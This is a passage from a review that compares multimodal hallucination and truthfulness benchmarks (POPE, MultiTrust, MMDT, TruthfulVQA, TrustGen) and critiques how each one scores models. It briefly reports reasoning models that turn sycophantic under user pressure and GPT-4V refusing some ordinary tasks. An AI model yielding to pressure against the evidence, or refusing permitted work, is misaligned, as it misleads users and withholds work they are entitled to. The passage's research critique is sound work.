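Yan and colleagues then built their own test of 4,000 open questions with human-checked answers. A judge model compares each answer with the correct one and also counts false claims in any added explanation. Scores on the original and reworded versions of the test had a correlation of 0.9856. The test also covers errors that CHAIR and POPE miss. GPT-4o gave a wrong main answer to 31% of the questions about objects, 23% of those about attributes and 39% of those about the scene, which include questions about relations between objects and text in the image. GPT-4o dates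 from 2024, but its results show that a test limited to objects can miss a model's weakest area.

### Can POPE still separate models?

*VHELM* (2024), a framework for vision-language models from Stanford and other institutions, tested 22 models on POPE and 20 other datasets. Gemini 1.5 Flash and IDEFICS2, a much smaller open model, tied for the highest accuracy on POPE at 88.9%. GPT-4o scored up to 87.9% and Claude 3 Opus 74.4%, an order few people would have chosen if ranking these models by general ability.

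By 2025, many of the models Neuhaus and Hein tested were right about more than 90% of present objects and more than 90% of absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein concluded that correcting the labels did little to make the test harder.

The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published POPE scores, so the newest evidence comes from smaller systems. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method for deciding when a model should examine parts of an image more closely. POPE marked as wrong 234 of the answers the system gave after a single view. With the corrected labels, 137 of these are right and 41 concern ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 real errors. The corrected accuracy across all single-view answers is 98.0%.

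When three quarters of the apparent errors come from incorrect labels, a difference of a point or two between good models means little on the original POPE. The corrected version is better, and the adversarial set still shows small differences between methods, but scores above 98% leave little room for improvement. POPE is now mainly useful for detecting weak models and biases such as always answering "yes".

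Researchers still use POPE and build variants of it. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a similar test based on another image collection, with questions about one present object and three absent ones per photograph. A model that always answered "no" would be 75% accurate on this variant and 50% accurate on POPE, so scores on the two tests are not comparable.

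### Invention or poor sight?

*VHELM* does not include hallucination among its nine aspects. It places POPE under visual perception, which it defines as "interpreting information in the image". A model that reports a toaster that isn't in the image therefore loses marks for perception, as it would for misreading an object that is there. *VHELM* also divides Bingo, a dataset made to study hallucination in GPT-4V, among fairness, multilinguality and robustness.

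A model that reports a nonexistent toaster in a kitchen may have mistaken a metal box for one, which is a perception error, or added it because kitchens usually have one, which is closer to invention. *GLSIM* (Park and Li, 2025) gives a real example of each. One model described a nonexistent dining table at a birthday party, probably because parties and tables often go together. Another error was a handbag reported in a picture of a motorcycle, apparently because the leather seat looked like one. POPE would count both errors as the same false "yes".

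In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to separate hallucinations caused by misreading the image from those caused by relying on common word patterns. They trained one model to name objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word of a caption from the earlier words alone. Then they checked which of the two was more likely to make the same mistakes as a captioning model. For example, a captioning model described a plate of food with broccoli "and a fork", although there was no fork. The word-predicting model also predicted a fork, but the image model did not. The captioning models that hallucinated most tended to make errors like those of the word-predicting model, which suggests that they relied too much on common word patterns.

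*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, August 2026) reached a different conclusion for attributes. The study asked three small models the same 3,597 questions about colours, materials and states, making 10,791 cases in total. The right answer was always "no". A typical question might ask whether a denim jacket is leather.

Before it answers, a model assigns one numerical score to "yes" and another to "no". Zhang and colleagues subtracted the "no" score from the "yes" score. They called the difference the visual signal when the model received the real image, and the language prior when it received a plain grey one. Depending on the model, the correlation with false "yes" answers was 0.755 to 0.835 for the visual signal, but only 0.066 to 0.177 for the language prior.

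This comparison is less informative than it looks. A model answers "yes" when its "yes" score is higher, so the sign of the visual signal determines the answer, and a strong correlation is partly built in. The signal also isn't purely visual, because the model still uses what it has learned about language when given the real image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this second point and limit their claim to how well the two scores predict errors. They also report no hallucinations in the 278 cases where the model favoured "yes" with the grey image but "no" with the real one. This result was guaranteed, because a model that favours "no" with the real image answers "no".

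The low correlation for the language prior is more informative, because the design does not force it to be low. It suggests that a general tendency to answer "yes" for a certain word explains few of the individual errors. Even so, language seems to matter for colours. The colour words that the models favoured with a grey image also tended to have more false "yes" answers (a correlation of 0.42), whereas for materials there was almost no correlation (0.03).

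Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by subtracting a multiple of the language prior from the visual signal. This reduced false "yes" answers about colours by 12 to 17 percentage points, but did not reduce those about materials in two of the three models. They interpret the reduction as the result of moving a badly placed threshold, but we would also expect it if habits of language contributed to the errors.

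Some of the errors about materials came from the labels. For steel, 18 of the 20 false "yes" answers checked in one model were about objects that did look metallic, and removing such cases reduced the error rate from 45.5% to 4.5%. The error rate for rubber stayed at 44.4%.

Even the errors about rubber may come from failing to use visual information rather than failing to detect it. In the one model whose internal layers were examined in detail, information about materials was still partly recoverable near the end of the computation, but the model didn't use it properly in its answer. The experiments could not show whether the cause was too few examples of materials in training or the way the model converts visual information into words. They also used only yes-or-no questions about known attributes, and the results may not apply to free descriptions or to larger models.

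## MultiTrust: hallucination absorbed into truthfulness

CHAIR and POPE count invented objects without regard to what caused them. MultiTrust, a trustworthiness framework for image-to-text models, sorts errors by their cause and has no category for hallucination. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MULTITRUST*, tested 21 models, four proprietary and 17 open, on 32 tasks. The tasks belong to five aspects of trustworthiness, each with two sub-aspects:

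| Aspect | Sub-aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Inherent deficiency; misguided mistakes | 7 |
| Safety | Toxic output; jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 6 |
| Robustness | Unusual inputs; deliberate attacks | 6 |
| Fairness | Stereotypes; bias and preference | 7 |
| Privacy | Awareness of private information; leaks | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues define truthfulness as agreement between a model's output and objective facts. TrustLLM and similar frameworks had divided it into behaviours such as hallucination and sycophancy, but Zhang and colleagues thought these categories described only the visible phenomena. They divide errors by cause instead, borrowing from biology the idea that an organism's traits depend on both its genes and its environment. Inherent deficiencies come from the model's own limits, such as gaps in its training, while misguided mistakes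 come from misleading input.

Suppose a model reports a toaster in a kitchen photograph that has none. The error is an inherent deficiency if the user only asked for a description, but a misguided mistake if the user asked what colour the toaster was.

### The seven truthfulness tasks

Tasks T.1 to T.4 test for inherent deficiency, and T.5 to T.7 test for misguided mistakes. All the models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are out of date.

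| Task | What the model had to do | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| T.1 | Recognise objects, attributes and scenes, locate an object, and read text | Averages: objects 81%, attributes 73%, scenes 82%, locating 24%, reading 47% |
| T.2 | Judge positions and the order of events, compare things, use common sense, and do maths, coding and translation | Averages of 54% to 69%, where guessing would give 50% |
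| T.3 | Answer the same question under three different instructions | The best instruction raised the average from 29% to 34% on maths |
| T.4 | Answer a factual question with a helpful image | Nearly all models did better than with text alone |
| T.5 | Answer a question about an image despite a false detail in the question | Gemini-Pro 65%, average 32% |
| T.6 | Interpret mirrors, illusions and other deceptive images | Mirrors and illusions were the hardest |
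| T.7 | Answer a factual question with a misleading image | The average fell from 62% without an image to 46% |

The object questions in T.1 resemble POPE's adversarial set. Each model answered five questions about each of 50 photographs. Two were about objects in the picture, and three were about absent objects that often appear with them, such as a ship with the sea. A model that always answered "yes" would score 40%, and MiniGPT-4-L2, which strongly favoured "yes", scored 40.8%. Like POPE's F1, the published accuracies count overlooked and invented objects together as errors.

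To locate an object, a model had to give the coordinates of a box around it. The answer counted as correct if the overlap between this box and the true one was more than half of the total area they covered. Zhang and colleagues highlight three models that scored 80.8% to 93.2% on object questions but 8% to 42% on locating. Among all the models, three scored 0% on locating, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 72%, and GPT-4V refused to do the task. Some low scores may also reflect how models write coordinates, since GPT-4 had to convert them to a common format before scoring.

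Questions in T.5 contain a false detail that the model should be able to ignore. One question asks "What is this Chinese festival?" about a picture of Halloween, and LLaVA-RLHF answered that it was the Mid-Autumn Festival. TrustLLM's comparable task rewards a model for correcting the user, whereas T.5 mainly tests whether the model reaches the right answer despite the false detail. The two MiniGPT-4 models scored 39% and 36%, better than most open models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models paid too little attention to the question for the false detail to mislead them.

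T.6 uses 150 images with two questions each. In one photograph, three distant people seem to be standing on a frying pan. Another shows a pineapple with pink flesh, which MiniGPT-4-L2 called yellow. This is an attribute hallucination, and the model probably relied on the typical colour, as it might with an ordinary picture. MultiTrust classifies the error as a misguided mistake because the picture is unusual, but would classify a wrong colour for an ordinary kettle as an inherent deficiency.

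### Questions that do not need an image

T.4 and T.7 measure how images affect a model's answers to questions that can be answered without them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 100 factual questions about obscure points of science, history, mythology and other subjects. Each model answered every question without an image, with a helpful one, with a misleading one and with nine irrelevant ones (three each of random noise, blocks of colour and unrelated photographs). For a question about the capital of Australia, a misleading image might show the Sydney Opera House.

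| Model | No image | Irrelevant images | Misleading image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini-Pro 1.0 | 75% | 76% | 60% |
| InternVL-Chat | 69% | 67% | 66% |
| InstructBLIP | 45% | 31% | 14% |
| Average of all 21 models | 62% | 57% | 46% |

Zhang and colleagues also express the damage as a share of the original accuracy:

deterioration rate = (accuracy without an image − accuracy with a misleading image) ÷ accuracy without an image

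For Claude 3 this is (78 − 32) ÷ 78, or 59%.

Claude 3 lost about half of its correct text-only answers when an unrelated image was added to the question. POPE can't be used to detect this problem, because all its questions are about the image and there is no text-only result for comparison. It also tests for a different kind of error, in which the model describes something that isn't in the picture, such as an invented toaster. The errors here are factual, such as naming the wrong capital, and the picture somehow triggers them.

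However, the scores don't separate false answers from refusals. GPT-4 judged only whether each answer matched the reference, so a model that declined to answer because the image was irrelevant would have been marked wrong, just like one that invented an answer. The text-only score is also not always a sound baseline. MiniGPT-4-13B scored 43% without an image and 62% with irrelevant images, because it sometimes gave no real answer when prompted with text alone.

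### How much of the score is competence?

Many of these tasks measure ability more than honesty or restraint. A model loses marks for truthfulness if it can't solve a geometry problem, translate a Chinese phrase or draw a box around a dog. It can also lose marks for refusing. GPT-4V scored only 46% on reading text, partly because its safeguards stopped it from reading verification codes.

Across the 21 models, overall trustworthiness and general ability had a correlation of 0.60. Overall trustworthiness combines all five aspects, so this figure doesn't show how closely truthfulness alone follows ability. The correlation also comes partly from overlapping test questions. Zhang and colleagues measured general ability with two existing tests, MME and MMBench, but adapted many of their truthfulness questions from MME, including all the scene questions in T.1 and much of T.2.

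Even the score for resisting misleading images depends mostly on knowledge. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 70% accuracy without an image and 30% accuracy with a misleading one, but the published scores match weights of 80% and 20%:

Claude 3: 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 32 = 68.8

InternVL-Chat: 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 66 = 68.4

Claude 3 comes out slightly ahead, although the misleading images cost it 46 points and InternVL-Chat only 3.

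In MultiTrust, a model that sees and reasons better will usually also become more "truthful". *TruthfulQA* (2021) tried to avoid this dependence on ability by concentrating on falsehoods that models imitate from human writing, on the grounds that making models larger was unlikely to remove them.

### MultiTrust-X

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) extended the framework into MultiTrust-X. It kept the five aspects and 32 tasks, increased the number of models to 30 and added a comparison of eight methods for making models more trustworthy. Proprietary models took the first four places, led by GPT-4V. The correlation between trustworthiness and general ability was now 0.69.

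The new work also made the link between truthfulness and competence explicit. Zhang and colleagues used scores on truthfulness tasks to test whether safety training had damaged a model's general abilities.

Two of the eight methods were designed to reduce hallucination, and both had done well on POPE and similar tests. RLAIF-V trains a model on another model's feedback about its answers. Visual Contrastive Decoding changes how the model chooses each word, by comparing its scores for the real image with its scores for a corrupted copy. Zhang and colleagues applied them to the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B (higher scores are better in both columns):

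| Version of the model | Inherent deficiency | Misguided mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1 | 48.4 |
| With RLAIF-V | 50.4 | 38.4 |
| With Visual Contrastive Decoding | 52.6 | 39.8 |

RLAIF-V raised the score on T.1, the basic perception task, from 66.9 to 74.6, but both truthfulness scores fell, the one for misguided mistakes by 10 points. MultiTrust-X's truthfulness scores alone would suggest that training against hallucination made the model less truthful, even though its POPE results improved. The comparison covers a single small model, so other models might respond differently.

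### The case for two separate concepts

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, call hallucination and truthfulness "related but distinct". Their paper is a revision of *The Mirage of Multimodality* (Ji, Fang and colleagues, May 2025). By their definition, a model hallucinates when it makes up facts in response to ordinary, harmless input, usually because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. They define truthfulness as the ability to keep giving answers that agree with the evidence when the prompt is misleading.

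Their test, TruthfulVQA, has 5,000 images, most of them from the web and about a tenth generated by AI. They include optical illusions, misleading camera angles, hidden objects, invented animals and faked historical scenes. Each image comes with three multiple-choice questions, one for each level of difficulty. The scores are averages for more than 50 models:

| Level | Type of question | Example | Accuracy |
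|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain perception | How many people are in the image? | 82% |
| 2 | Contains a misleading suggestion | How far is the sun from the person's foot? | 55% |
| 3 | Builds on false premises | After claims about the evolution and intelligence of horses: can they now play the accordion? | 45% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The example questions are about quite different things, so some of the drop may come from the questions being harder rather than misleading.

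Fifty people wrote and labelled the questions, and at least five of them checked each item. Fang and colleagues required human checking because a model that is easily misled may also be bad at judging whether another model has been misled. They tested this on 812 pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4o's choice matched the human one 57% of the time, barely above chance, while a smaller model they had trained for this task matched it 88% of the time. MultiTrust also relied on GPT-4 for several tasks, but there GPT-4 compared answers with a known correct one, which is easier.

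### Slower reasoning

Fang and colleagues mainly found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did worse on TruthfulVQA than chat models from the same families. They measured how far the correct option's score was ahead of the highest-scoring wrong option's in three pairs of related models. As the questions became more misleading, this lead shrank more in the reasoning model of each pair than in the chat model.

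Reasoning models were also more overconfident than chat models. Fang and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 0.16 to 0.25 for chat models and larger for all the reasoning models, reaching 0.325 for QVQ-72B. They think a reasoning model tends to commit to its first interpretation and elaborate on it, while a chat model is more likely to consider alternatives.

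The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Fang and colleagues told five chat models to reason step by step, without changing the models themselves. The accuracy of all five fell, by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. This suggests that writing out the steps can itself reduce accuracy on such questions. It doesn't prove the explanation about first interpretations, since the models might also lose track of the image as their answers grow longer. The claim that larger reasoning models are more vulnerable has weaker support, because it rests largely on three models from different families.

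MultiTrust-X reports a more favourable result for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests, once with direct answers and once with written-out reasoning before each answer. The version with reasoning scored 70.0 on basic perception, compared with 66.1 for the version with direct answers. The experiment compared two kinds of safety training on mostly straightforward questions, so it doesn't contradict the results on misleading ones.

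### Is hallucination only a form of untruthfulness?

Fang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction as MultiTrust. They use "hallucination" for roughly what MultiTrust calls inherent deficiency, and "truthfulness" for resistance to what MultiTrust calls misguided mistakes. The main difference is that MultiTrust uses "truthfulness" to cover both.

Two results support measuring the halves of truthfulness separately. RLAIF-V improved LLaVA's basic perception but made it more vulnerable to misleading input. Claude 3 and InternVL-Chat had almost the same score on T.7, but only one was easily distracted.

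The halves aren't independent, though. Several models that did badly on basic perception in MultiTrust also did badly on deceptive images. Long reasoning can also do harm without misleading prompts. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* reports that models hallucinate more as their reasoning gets longer, because they attend less to the image and rely more on language priors. Tian and colleagues (2026), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, traced errors on basic visual questions to the same kind of inattention to the image. By the definitions of Fang and colleagues, one cause would then produce both hallucination and untruthfulness.

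Their definitions also depend on whether a prompt is misleading, which isn't always clear. A user who asks about the colour of a nonexistent toaster may be testing the model or may have misremembered the kitchen, and the model's false answer is the same in both cases. *Tone Matters* (2026) criticises earlier work for classifying prompts only as adversarial or benign. MMDT, the next framework, counts some errors caused by misleading prompts as hallucinations.

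Another reason not to restrict truthfulness to misleading prompts is that most people would call an answer untruthful if a model invented a court case in reply to a plain question. MultiTrust's broader use of the word therefore seems better, and it matches the usage in TrustLLM and *CLINIC*. But Fang and colleagues are right that a test with ordinary questions can't show how a model behaves under pressure, and neither can a single truthfulness score.

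Even "misguided mistakes" combines different problems. A model may fail to notice a false detail, or it may notice the detail and agree with the user anyway, which is sycophancy. *PENDULUM* (2025) treats sycophancy in multimodal models as separate from hallucination. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and Siauw, 2026) tested reasoning models with users who asserted a wrong answer, and scored the written reasoning separately from the final answer. On a set of medical images, when the user kept pressing over several turns, the most affected model's reasoning was sycophantic in 95.7% of cases.

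Scoring only final answers can hide visual errors too. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2026) reduced how often reasoning models misdescribed images in their intermediate steps, while final-answer accuracy stayed about the same. A model can therefore hallucinate in its reasoning, still answer correctly, and would get full marks on MultiTrust.

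## MMDT: hallucination as a category of its own

MultiTrust treats hallucination as part of truthfulness, so readers cannot look up how often a model invents things. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025), a multimodal successor to DecodingTrust, makes hallucination one of its six categories and has no category for truthfulness. The other five are safety, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness (coping with inputs that someone has altered to cause errors) and out-of-distribution robustness (coping with inputs unlike the training data).

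MMDT covers both text-to-image and image-to-text models, so its definition of hallucination has to apply to both. Xu and colleagues define it as output that "deviates from the expected response" even though the input is clear, straightforward, free of adversarial noise and understandable to a person. An image-to-text model might describe objects that are not in the image, and a text-to-image model might leave out objects requested in the prompt.

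MMDT's basic object test for text-to-image models treats omissions differently from CHAIR. It scores the share of requested objects that appear in the picture, so leaving out a requested kettle lowers the score, but adding an unrequested toaster does not. CHAIR penalises a caption for mentioning objects that are not in the image, but not for leaving out objects that are.

### Six scenarios and five tasks

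The tests cover six situations, called scenarios, in which models seemed likely to hallucinate.

| Scenario | Example for an image-to-text model | Example for a text-to-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (ordinary but difficult items) | Say what a surfboard is leaning on (a wheelbarrow) | Draw three people, two baseball bats and a ball |
| Distraction | Count three cats when only two have red boxes around them | Draw an object whose name appears among programming symbols such as # or // |
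| Counterfactual reasoning | Say what colour a laptop would be if it swapped places with another | Draw a zebra and a giraffe, but with a panda in place of the zebra and the giraffe removed |
| Co-occurrence | Describe a tennis player's racket after the ball has vanished from the photograph | Draw Abbey Road with only two musicians |
| Misleading context | Answer a question about an object that is not there | Draw a square oven after a discussion of other oven shapes |
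| Text in images | Read the misspelt word "diffcult" | Write "quite" after an explanation of "quiet" |

Each scenario except text in images has tasks on object recognition, counting, attributes, spatial relations and actions. Only image-to-text models get questions about actions, because Xu and colleagues thought it too hard to judge fairly whether a generated picture shows the right action. The counterfactual questions also leave out actions.

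The co-occurrence scenario most resembles POPE's adversarial set. Xu and colleagues counted which things appear together in the captions of MSCOCO, the photograph collection behind CHAIR and POPE. For common pairs, they used an image-editing model to remove one of the two, such as the ball beside a racket. For rare pairs, they generated pictures that contained both. A third group of images uses famous scenes, such as a Last Supper with eleven people. A model that relies on what usually appears together will report the missing ball or count thirteen diners.

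MMDT uses software to score the models. For generated pictures, GroundingDINO finds the objects and their positions, and a version of LLaVA answers questions about attributes, such as whether a fire hydrant is rusty. For text answers, the language model Llama 3 usually compares the response with a list of accepted answers, so a model that declines to answer loses the same marks as one that invents an answer.

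### Choosing the hardest items

For the natural selection scenario, Xu and colleagues built 2,000 candidates for each task from MSCOCO's captions and labels. They ran three other models, which they call surrogates, on these candidates and kept the ones the surrogates did worst on. That left 100 questions per task for image-to-text models and 125 prompts per task for text-to-image models, or 500 items for each type of model. The other scenarios also have 500 items each, except co-occurrence, which has 400. People checked the items and their labels.

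The surrogates for image-to-text models were versions of LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. Their accuracy before and after the selection shows how strong the filter was:

| Scenario | Surrogates' accuracy on all candidates | Surrogates' accuracy on the chosen items |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 44% to 51% | 0% |
| Distraction | 42% to 50% | 30% to 45% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 33% to 38% | 4% to 7% |
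| Co-occurrence | 54% to 61% | 43% to 57% |
| Misleading context | 7% to 36% | 0% to 14% |
| Text in images | 32% to 38% | 10% to 18% |

A score on the chosen questions therefore doesn't estimate how often a model hallucinates in everyday use. Suppose a model answers 1,800 of the 2,000 candidate questions correctly (90%). If 75 of its 200 errors are among the 100 chosen questions, its published score will be 25%. We can't recover the 90% from the 25%, because MMDT gives results for the full pool only for the surrogates.

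Comparing scenarios is also risky, because the filter was much stronger in some than in others. All ten image-to-text models did better on distraction than on natural selection (GPT-4o, for example, scored 57.8% and 25.3%, respectively). This is because the distraction items were easier to begin with: they came from questions that the surrogates had answered well without the misleading red boxes that this scenario adds.

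Xu and colleagues conclude that simple additions like red boxes can easily trigger hallucinations. Their figures for the full pool suggest the effect is small, since adding the boxes lowered the three surrogates' accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

The selection can also disadvantage models that resemble a surrogate. One of the ten models tested was another version of LLaVA, and it had the lowest score on natural selection (16.1%). It may simply have been a weak model, but it was also the most likely to fail on the same inputs as a surrogate.

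Questions with a wrong or doubtful answer key are also more likely to survive the selection, since all three surrogates will probably "fail" a question if its key is wrong. One sample attribute question asks what a man posing with a snowboard would feel if it suddenly started to slide downhill. The accepted answers are "happy", "joyful" and similar words, although "alarmed" seems at least as reasonable and nothing in the photograph shows which is right. The human check should have removed some questions like this, but those that remained could partly explain GPT-4o's score of 8% on the chosen attribute questions.

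### What the models scored

The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are now history. They are averages over the tasks in each scenario, with the leading model in brackets:

| Scenario | Ten image-to-text models | Eight text-to-image models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 16.1% to 28.5% (Nova Pro) | 16.5% to 33.4% (DALL·E 3) |
| Distraction | 48.6% to 70.0% (Nova Pro) | 37.8% to 54.3% (DALL·E 3) |
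| Counterfactual reasoning | 19.9% to 50.7% (GPT-4o) | 13.3% to 33.5% (DALL·E 3) |
| Co-occurrence | 42.1% to 53.7% (GPT-4o) | 27.0% to 48.0% (Flux) |
| Misleading context | 8.2% to 80.4% (Nova Lite) | 23.8% to 45.8% (DALL·E 3) |
| Text in images | 11.0% to 38.8% (Llama 3.2) | 11.2% to 60.4% (Flux) |
| Average | 31.3% to 46.9% (Nova Pro) | 24.7% to 39.7% (Flux) |

Both overall leaders rank first because of a single scenario. DALL·E 3 came first in four of the six text-to-image scenarios, but Flux has the higher overall average because it was far better at writing words in pictures. Without that scenario, DALL·E 3 would average 42.2% and Flux 35.5%. Flux's score for misleading context seems to be a misprint. The overview gives 23.8% and an appendix gives 41.6%, but the four task scores average 35.6%. Using 35.6% would raise Flux's overall average to 41.6%, which is probably where the appendix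 figure came from.

Among image-to-text models, Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite led because of their scores on misleading context, 70.8% and 80.4%. If misleading context were excluded, GPT-4o would be first with 44.9%, ahead of Llama 3.2 with 44.5% and Nova Pro with 42.1%.

The marking rule for that scenario is unusually crude. Each question contains something false, and an answer counts as correct if it includes a negative word such as "no" or "not". Xu and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the rule on 93. But the rule would accept "I am not sure" and reject a correction without a negative word. If one model tends to phrase its corrections that way, the error in its score could be much larger than 7 points.

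On misleading counting questions, Nova Lite scored 94% and GPT-4o 22%, although the two models counted about equally well in the natural selection, distraction and counterfactual reasoning scenarios. This difference probably has more to do with how readily, and in what words, a model contradicts the user than with how well it sees the number of objects. That behavior is close to what other frameworks test as sycophancy and to what MultiTrust calls a misguided mistake, and the other three scenarios don't appear to measure it.

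On pictures of objects that rarely appear together, both Nova models scored exactly 0% for recognising objects, while the other eight models scored 44% to 73%. The 0% scores look like a fault, possibly in how the test was run or marked.

### The same tasks under robustness

MMDT's robustness categories repeat several of the hallucination tasks. Adversarial robustness also tests objects, attributes and spatial relations, but GPT-4o averaged 90.0% on it and 44.6% on hallucination. Someone who saw only these two scores might conclude that GPT-4o handles deliberate attacks better than ordinary photographs.

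The items differ in almost every respect. To make the attacked object pictures, Xu and colleagues chose ten kinds of object from MSCOCO's list and generated pictures of them. They then altered the pixels so that the numerical features of a dog picture, for example, came closer to those of a cat picture. They kept the pictures that misled a surrogate model and showed them to the models under test.

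The question about objects was what the image contained, and the questions about attributes were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bike was black. The natural selection questions, by contrast, are open questions about details of crowded photographs. Only the spatial questions are nearly the same in both categories, with four possible answers such as "left" and "above".

The attack itself had little effect on GPT-4o, which scored 91.9% on the pictures before the changes. It had a larger effect on LLaVA, whose average fell from 89.3% to 70.0%. LLaVA scored only 26.1% on object pictures designed to mislead the other version of LLaVA, but over 95% on those aimed at Qwen-VL or InstructBLIP. The drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of robustness than the accuracy after the attack.

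Part of the gap between 90.0% and 44.6% comes from how the scores are averaged. The hallucination score gives each task equal weight, while the adversarial robustness score gives each picture equal weight, and 1,064 of the 1,948 pictures belong to the object task, the easiest one for GPT-4o. If the three tasks had equal weight, GPT-4o's robustness score would be 81.5%. The two Nova models' robustness scores seem to have been averaged by task, which puts them about 8 points lower than averaging by picture would.

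Out-of-distribution robustness allows a fairer comparison, because its image-to-text questions come from the same pool of photographs and questions as natural selection. Here Xu and colleagues distorted the photographs, for example by blurring them, and kept items that the surrogates had answered correctly before the distortion and wrongly after it. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Task | Natural selection (hallucination) | Out-of-distribution photographs before blur, noise or pixelation | The same photographs afterwards | Attacked pictures (adversarial robustness) |
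|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 14% | 80% | 69% | 98% |
| Attributes | 8% | 64% | 57% | 93% |
| Spatial relations | 32% | 62% | 54% | 54% |

GPT-4o recognised 14% of the objects in one selection of undistorted photographs and 80% in the other. Both selections come from the same pool, so the gap reflects which questions the surrogates failed and is not evidence for or against a special weakness called hallucination.

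### Three objects or two

The contrast is even greater when text-to-image models have to place objects correctly. Xu and colleagues report spatial accuracy below 3% for every model under natural selection, although their detailed results list 4.8% for Nova Canvas. DALL·E 3 reached 51.2% under adversarial robustness.

In this case the low scores come from much harder prompts rather than from the selection, because the surrogates scored only about 1% across all 2,000 candidates. One prompt asks for a ball above a cup, with the cup to the right of a baseball glove and the glove to the left of the ball. A typical adversarial prompt names two objects and one relation, such as a bird above a vase, followed by extra characters chosen to mislead the model. DALL·E 3 scored 65.3% on the two-object prompts without such attacks, so the attacks lowered its score by 14 points, far less than the gap between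 the two categories.

A score near 1% also suggests that wrong positions aren't the main problem. If the pictures contained all three objects in random places, some of the relations would be right by chance. In most of the pictures, the program must have failed to find at least one of the three objects, unless the marking was stricter than described.

Even within the hallucination category, text-to-image models' spatial accuracy depends heavily on the prompts. The figure of less than 3% applies only to one set of three-object prompts. DALL·E 3 and Flux reached 24% with misleading context, and Flux reached 45% in the co-occurrence scenario.

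### Does the category hold together?

MMDT classifies many failures by what was done to the input, while most definitions of hallucination are based on what is wrong with the output. For example, if a model reports four cats in a photograph of three, MMDT counts the error as a hallucination when the photograph is unaltered or has red boxes drawn on it. It counts the same error against out-of-distribution robustness when the photograph is blurred, and against adversarial robustness when an attacker has changed the pixels.

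Prompts for text-to-image models follow the same pattern. MMDT tests hallucination with programming symbols around an object's name, adversarial robustness with a spelling mistake, and out-of-distribution robustness with a rewrite in Shakespearean English. The same object may be missing from the image in all three cases.

The definition of hallucination doesn't justify these boundaries. It requires clear, straightforward input without adversarial noise, but Xu and colleagues chose the programming symbols because they had seen them make models overlook objects, and placed the red boxes to confuse models when they count. Misleading prompts are hardly straightforward. Natural selection and most of the co-occurrence items do fit the definition well.

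Counterfactual reasoning may not belong in the hallucination category for another reason. In one question, the model must say how many chairs would remain if someone removed two. A model might see every chair and then subtract wrongly, which most people would call a reasoning error. Similarly, a text-to-image model that produces illegible letters has drawn badly, but it hasn't necessarily invented anything. Xu and colleagues attribute hallucination to a weak connection with the image, uneven attention to words and pictures, and poor reasoning. A model could have any one of these problems without the others.

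If all six scenarios measured a single tendency, they should rank models in a similar order. But the published scores for distraction and co-occurrence rank the ten image-to-text models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.71 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Excluding the two Nova models, whose zeros are suspicious, changes this only to −0.60. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the different filters may have affected the order, but the result does not support treating the average as a measure of one trait.

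There is still a good case for a separate category, because it makes failures visible that a truthfulness score could hide and it brought text-to-image models into the comparison. None of the five earlier multimodal benchmarks that Xu and colleagues list tested those models for hallucination. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to video and kept hallucination as one of five categories. For comparing models, though, the scores for single scenarios are more useful than the average. The co-occurrence score is the best guide to whether a model reports what is usual instead of what is in the image.

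Even with a separate category for hallucination, MMDT tests for some hallucinations elsewhere. Its fairness tests include what Xu and colleagues call overkill fairness, in which a model sacrifices historical accuracy for diversity, for example by drawing the American Founding Fathers as people of various races and genders. By this measure, 45% to 64% of the text-to-image models' pictures of historical groups were inaccurate. These inaccurate pictures would count as hallucinations under any definition that includes factuality, but they don't affect a model's hallucination score in MMDT.

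## TrustGen: one framework with three definitions

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* introduced the TrustGen framework in February 2025. TrustGen defines hallucination separately for each kind of model it tests, whereas MMDT applied one definition to two kinds. TrustGen tests 19 text models, ten image-to-text models and eight text-to-image models under shared headings, including truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. For text models, it divides truthfulness into hallucination, sycophancy and honesty.

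Like HalluLens, TrustGen tries to keep its questions new. One component collects raw material from the web, existing datasets or another model. A second turns this material into test items, and a third rewords them, for example by turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. People then check that the rewording has not changed the meaning.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustGen*, a later version of the work that covers 39 models, call the scheme a "unified taxonomy". They still list resistance to hallucination among the main weaknesses of leading models. In the 2025 version, though, what counts as truthful depends on the kind of model:

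| Kind of model | TrustGen's definition | What the output has to agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Hallucination is plausible content that conflicts with facts or user requirements | The facts, the user's request |
| Image-to-text | Hallucination is plausible content that conflicts with common sense or the visual context, depending on the prompt | Common sense, the image |
| Text-to-image | No heading for hallucination; truthfulness means making the image the user asked for | The prompt |

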